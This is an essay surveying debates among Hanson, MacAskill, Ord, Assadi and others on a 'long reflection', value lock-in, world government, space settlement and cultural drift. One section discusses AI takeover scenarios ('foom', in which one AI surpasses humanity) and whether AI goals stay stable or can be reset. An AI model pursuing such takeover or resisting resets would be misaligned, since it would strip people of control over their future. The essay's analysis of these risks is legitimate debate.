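One remedy is to give everyone a share that they cannot sell. In the 1990s, Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies, but many sold them cheaply and a few owners gained control. Another remedy is to allocate only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and decide on each further shell of the same thickness later. That would leave almost everything open, because a sphere with a radius of 1,000 light-years has a thousandth of the volume of one with a radius of 10,000. Somebody would still have to keep early settlers out of the outer shells.

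Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), doubt that the first division would be final. Trade moves resources to the people who value them most, and hoarding encourages others to invent substitutes. John D. Rockefeller's early lead in oil did not last, and the US government broke up his company, Standard Oil. They argue that clear, medium-sized private holdings usually work better than common ownership or an equal split among everyone, even if the first to arrive keep what they seize. But that rule also starts a race to arrive first, and the resources used in the race count against it.

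Goldstein and Salib's case for markets relies partly on a result from welfare economics. Under ideal conditions, competitive trade leads to an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. This can be true even if one person owns almost everything, so they look to democracy for redistribution. If AI put most people out of work, most voters would want redistribution.

They also explain why elites might agree to it. When elites fear a revolt, they can promise to share their wealth, but nobody has reason to trust them to keep the promise once the danger passes. Giving people the vote makes the promise more credible, because the vote is hard to take back. This incentive would disappear if technology made revolt impossible. Goldstein and Salib reply that technology might also give ordinary citizens access to powerful weapons, which would preserve the incentive but would be frightening.

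Because ems would be cheap to copy, they could outvote human owners in a democracy. In a city of a trillion ems and eight billion humans, one vote each would give humans less than 1 percent of the vote. The ems could then vote for the transfers that Hanson describes, from humans to themselves. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly, but that weighting votes by an em's speed might be feasible.

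Goldstein and Salib see a similar danger in AI voters, since anyone with enough computing power could create their own supporters. They suggest limiting AI systems' combined share of the vote, restricting how fast they reproduce, or denying the vote to those that simply do what a particular person wants. A constitution could stop an ordinary majority from changing these rules. They think all sides should prefer such rules if rigging elections is costly, uncertain and likely to destroy the benefits of democracy for everyone. A group that was sure it would win and keep what it took would not have this reason to agree.

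## Hanson's objections to the long reflection and to central control of values

Ord compares his plan to designing a constitution for humanity. In the passages that Hanson reproduces on Overcoming Bias, Ord points out that people usually manage risk by trial and error, which cannot work for a disaster that nobody survives. So he would make humanity safe first, with as few binding international rules as possible, and reflect afterwards. He wants people to be confident about the broad shape of their aims before each step that could lock in much of the future, such as redesigning human biology, but he doesn't expect them to finish moral philosophy.

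MacAskill also wants the reflecting society to keep its options open. He favours free speech, political experiments and, if possible, more cultural diversity.

Both can argue that waiting loses little. If the resources of space stay usable for ten billion years, a wait of 10,000 years gives up about a millionth of that time, and even a slightly better decision would be worth more than that. But Hanson worries that the pause might never end, and a 1 percent risk of that would mean an expected loss 10,000 times as large as the loss from the wait itself.

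### How a pause could become permanent

Hanson begins his October 2021 argument with the claim that people's ordinary choices tend to move together and, within a few decades, add up to changes that a society could reverse only at enormous cost. For example, nobody decided that whole cities should depend on cars, but rebuilding those cities now would be ruinously expensive.

Preventing all such change for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war or deflecting an asteroid. A government can monitor weapons programmes while leaving most of life alone, but to stop gradual change it would have to supervise how people everywhere work, raise children and use new tools.

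Hanson expects people who grow up under these controls to get used to a static world of debate about values, and many to see it as ideal. If ending the pause requires a strong consensus, a small group can keep it going. With a 90 percent threshold, 11 percent of voters would be enough, and each new generation might add to their number. Hanson also quotes Felix Stocker, another critic, who asks why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

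Some effective altruists reply that a long reflection could allow changes that are expensive to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. It would allow cars but forbid launching a probe at nearly the speed of light, because nothing could catch it. With enough money and coordination, however, people could undo almost anything short of extinction, so this rule might forbid very little. A rule that also forbade changes that are too expensive to reverse would need an authority to judge which costs are too high.

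The veto problem depends on how the pause is supposed to end. If the pause had a fixed end date and a high threshold for extensions, a small group could block an extension rather than block the pause from ending. Whoever ran the pause would still have to give up power on that date.

Other defenders of the long reflection note that societies changed very slowly for most of human history, so people may be well suited to a static world. This makes a pause easier to maintain, but it also makes Hanson's fear more plausible.

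Some commenters reply more bluntly that they think Hanson has little interest in the long reflection's goal of making the future good by human standards. They consider the em world worse than a very long pause. Hanson answered that he does have values, and that the em world probably contains more of what he values than ours does. He prefers an unconstrained em era to an endless reflection, and he doubts that constraints chosen after a reflection would improve that era.

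The disagreement is therefore partly about values and partly about what a pause would achieve. Someone who shares Bostrom's or Alexander's doubts about whether such lives are worth having could accept all of Hanson's argument about the pause and still choose to pause.

Hanson also doubts that people would learn much by waiting. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which the AI researcher Katja Grace asks Hanson about delaying change to gain more control over future values. Hanson thinks a delay is unlikely to matter in the long run. He says that if people in 1960 had spent 20 years thinking about computers before building any, they probably wouldn't have come up with much. This is a good point about technology, but people could not call back a fleet of probes the way they could replace a bad computer.

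### Two routes to locked-in values

In his August 2022 review on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that MacAskill mixes up two ways for values to stop changing. One is takeover, in which a lasting power with stable values gains control and forbids deviations from them. The other is convergence, in which nobody takes over but competition gradually makes the "fittest" values the most common. The difference matters because a government strong enough to control competition might itself take over.

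MacAskill's fear of takeover depends partly on AI being immortal, since people can copy software exactly onto new machines. Hanson replies that immortality guarantees neither control nor stable values. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete constantly. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values change. Software also decays in practice, though its code can last forever.

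In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi gives a reason to think AI systems might be more stable than cities or firms. They could use error correction to preserve complex goals, and if those goals drifted anyway, somebody could reset the system to an earlier version, which nobody can do with a city. The reset works only if whoever controls the system notices the drift and still wants to undo it.

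Hanson thinks the only takeover scenario that nearly works is "foom", in which one AI improves itself so quickly that it soon surpasses all of humanity combined, and he considers this unlikely. Assadi describes slower routes to takeover. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, and he suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 percent to, say, 95 percent. But the same growth relative to everyone else would take that country only to about 75 percent. This might still be enough for conquest, but nuclear weapons could allow much poorer countries to resist.

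Hanson wrote in 2022 that he had explained his doubts about foom many times before. Those doubts predate today's AI systems, but faster progress in AI would not by itself show that a single power would win. Assadi notes that several countries might accelerate at about the same time, in which case none would necessarily pull far ahead.

Hanson adds that even a power that dominated Earth's civilization would meet grabby aliens in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not go unchallenged forever. A billion years is about 200,000 times as long as recorded history, so this would be little comfort to anyone living under a bad ruler. Assadi, crediting Lukas Finnveden, notes that the problem of competition returns whenever civilizations from different planets meet. This also weakens the hope that a long reflection could settle humanity's future permanently.

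MacAskill would limit competition between cultures to prevent harmful convergence. He raises the possibility of an international rule to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops a firm from dominating a market. He acknowledges the paradox that society would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in.

Hanson expects such regulation to speed up convergence instead. He suspects that many people want these controls because they think they already know the best values and fear those values would lose, though he credits MacAskill with more humility. Neither has data on how fast values converge under either arrangement.

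MacAskill now puts more emphasis on spreading power. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he argues against aiming at a fixed utopia, because people don't yet know what the best future looks like. He prefers "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself toward something good. He compares this to the US Constitutional Convention, which in his view locked in a decision-making process rather than a particular outcome. He also thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, and would reflect less without equals to challenge those views.

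This brings him closer to Hanson, but he and his colleagues have also worked out how a coalition of mostly democratic countries could build superintelligent AI. He admits a "huge tension" between that project and his fear of concentrated power. He sees the project mainly as safer than one run by the United States alone, since five democracies are unlikely to all become authoritarian. If each had a 20 percent chance of doing so and the risks were independent, the chance for all five would be 1 in 3,125. The risks would probably not be independent, however, and a coalition that remained democratic could still dominate everyone outside it.

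### Why a world government might close the frontier

In his Overcoming Bias post *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson predicts that a world government would want to restrict distant colonies because they could undo its policies. He expects the problems behind those policies to grow once artificial life speeds up natural selection in a few centuries.

Supervising the colonies would be difficult because decisions would have to wait for messages to cross space, and distant colonists could not take part in government as equals without slowing it down. Suppose each colony has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping control in any century. With ten colonies, the government has about a 1 percent chance of losing at least one that century. With 1,000 colonies, the chance is about 63 percent. A single escape could fill the galaxy with people who reject the government's rules, so banning distant colonies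 may look safer than supervising them.

Instead of banning settlement, a government could allow it under a narrow set of rules if a reliable enforcer travelled on every probe, as Forethought proposes. A ban might also fail. A commenter on Hanson's post points out that people escape even from North Korea, and asks what sort of tyranny could reduce escapes to zero forever. The few who escaped would be those who most wanted to leave, and their descendants would settle the frontier.

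In the conversation with Grace, Hanson sides with the people who want to leave. Lantz paraphrases him as fearing that humanity will become a "quiet" civilization that stays in the solar system and slowly decays. Hanson prefers the grabby future, even though our descendants would be very strange by our standards.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who also debated Hanson, would mostly accept a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. He thinks human biology gave most past cultures something worthwhile in common, but he doesn't have this confidence in AI. Hanson expects AI systems to inherit many human values because people build them to behave like humans. Inheriting them would make early AI systems more familiar, but their successors might not keep those values after a long period of competition.

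### Cultural drift

Hanson's recent writing is about cultural drift, a danger already under way. In *Our Big Oops*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that it results from damage humanity has done to the process that used to remove harmful customs. He compares cultural evolution to driving. To stay on the road, a driver must see and steer well enough for the car's speed, and a population of cultures needs enough variety and selection to keep up with changing conditions.

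He compares the world of about 1700 with the present:

| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, increasingly led by one global elite culture |
| Selection | War, famine and disease quickly removed cultures that went wrong | Wealth, health and peace protect them, and low fertility removes them slowly |
| Outside change | World population doubled in about 1,000 years | World economy doubles in less than 20 years |
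| Internal change | People tried to keep their traditions | People admire activists who change them |

Technology and business still improve quickly because individuals and firms can try new things separately. Norms about marriage, parenting or government are harder to test because people impose them on one another. Hanson gives the example of organ donation in an interview with Ivan, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. He says every country except Iran follows the same basic approach, so competition can reveal little about which rule works better.

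The argument also depends on most random changes being harmful. In *What If Culture Is Unstable?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson assumes that a randomly chosen culture would be "pretty dysfunctional". He sees falling fertility as the clearest sign of trouble. He expects population to peak and then decline, and the economy and innovation to decline after it, until small religious groups with many children replace today's dominant culture.

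The Amish, one of his examples, number about 400,000 and double every 20 years. At that rate there would be about 410 million of them after two centuries and 13 billion after three. The forecast holds only if their birth rate stays the same and most of their children remain Amish throughout. Ivan points out that conservative communities also lose members to less strict ones, which could help sustain a more modern society. Hanson replies that these less strict communities would not necessarily maintain modern society's technology or its habit of open inquiry, especially once the larger civilization had declined.

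Hanson told Ivan that he now expects a "big delay" before ems and starships. That forecast depends on innovation falling along with the human population. AI systems that do research could sustain innovation even as the population falls.

Cultural drift gives Hanson another reason to oppose a world government that controls values. If the whole world shared one culture and it went wrong, there would be no other culture to replace it. But by Hanson's own account of history, a world without a central government can lose its variety too. Ivan suggests that capitalism helped to dissolve the old peasant cultures, while Hanson mainly blames nation-states, which created larger markets to become richer and stronger. Either way, preventing a world government would not bring the variety back.

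"Harmful" also has a narrow meaning in this argument, where a custom is maladaptive if the people who follow it eventually disappear, whether or not their lives were good. Hanson replies that a lineage has to survive to achieve anything else in the long run. When Ivan asks why someone so relaxed about AI descendants worries about this, Hanson advises people to choose the few things they care about most and combine them with habits that help a culture survive. He would like to save open inquiry but is not convinced that capitalism would favour it.

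The possible remedies Hanson lists are unattractive. The world could split into many insular groups, or poverty, war and disease could return. Markets could also take over more decisions. Companies might run governments for profit, or raise children in orphanages and sell them at 18. Hanson says these market ideas belong on the list, though they are not his favourite. In October 2026 he began *Directed Culture Trials* by warning that civilizations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation".

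Better reasoning might be one of those ways. A commenter on Overcoming Bias thinks some people can predict the effects of social change fairly well, but that they are hard to hear in today's public debate. If so, deliberation could take over part of selection's former role, as MacAskill hopes.

### Choosing the future without a world government

Assadi fears a world government, but he also takes the danger of uncontrolled competition seriously. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory.

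He identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or defences so strong that a group could ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without at least one of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

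Suppose you put these probabilities at 50, 70 and 60 percent. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 21 percent, assuming humanity survives and keeps control of its AI. Putting all three at 20 percent would bring the minimum below 1 percent, but that would take a lot of confidence in each safeguard. The calculation gives only a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition.

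Separate powers can sometimes coordinate on their own, which challenges Hanson's view that a long pause needs a world government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, avoided overfishing by drawing lots for numbered spots and moving one spot along each day, and they policed the system themselves. Countries also agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Both cases involved a narrow activity, though, and the fishers could easily see who had taken the wrong spot. Assadi suggests that governments might one day build machines together to enforce their treaties, but each side would have to trust that the other had not hidden a flaw in the design.

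Assadi is cautious about acting on his own analysis. If competition shapes history as strongly as he fears, efforts to redirect history may achieve little. Moving toward a world government would also increase the risk of global tyranny. He quotes Caplan's warning that a worldwide totalitarian state would have no rivals to expose its failures and could protect itself by avoiding all change. Hanson has a similar fear about the long reflection.

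Assadi doesn't settle whether an evolutionary future would be bad. He notes that competition helped produce a world with many good things in it, but that what spreads best isn't necessarily what is morally best. Hanson's case against control is incomplete without explaining how far the two overlap.

### A partial or voluntary pause

Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time while they consider an important decision. A pause on launching interstellar probes, or on building the most powerful AI, could leave ordinary life largely unrestricted, so his objection that a long reflection must control everything would not apply.

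Other parts of his argument would still apply. Some supporters of a pause imagine a moratorium on powerful AI that lasts for decades, until governments reach a consensus, which would let a few governments prolong it indefinitely. A launch ban would probably be easiest to enforce at first, while there were few launch sites and, as Hanson argued in 2008, the economy near Earth was still growing fast enough to outmatch anyone who broke away.

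A voluntary pause would not need a world government. People who wanted to reflect could stay, and everyone else could leave. But even if only 1 percent left, their descendants could settle every star within reach while the other 99 percent were still deliberating. Those who stayed might keep the solar system, especially if defence is as strong as Hanson assumes. They could keep a share of the other stars only if those who left agreed to reserve it for them, and someone would have to enforce that agreement across many light-years.
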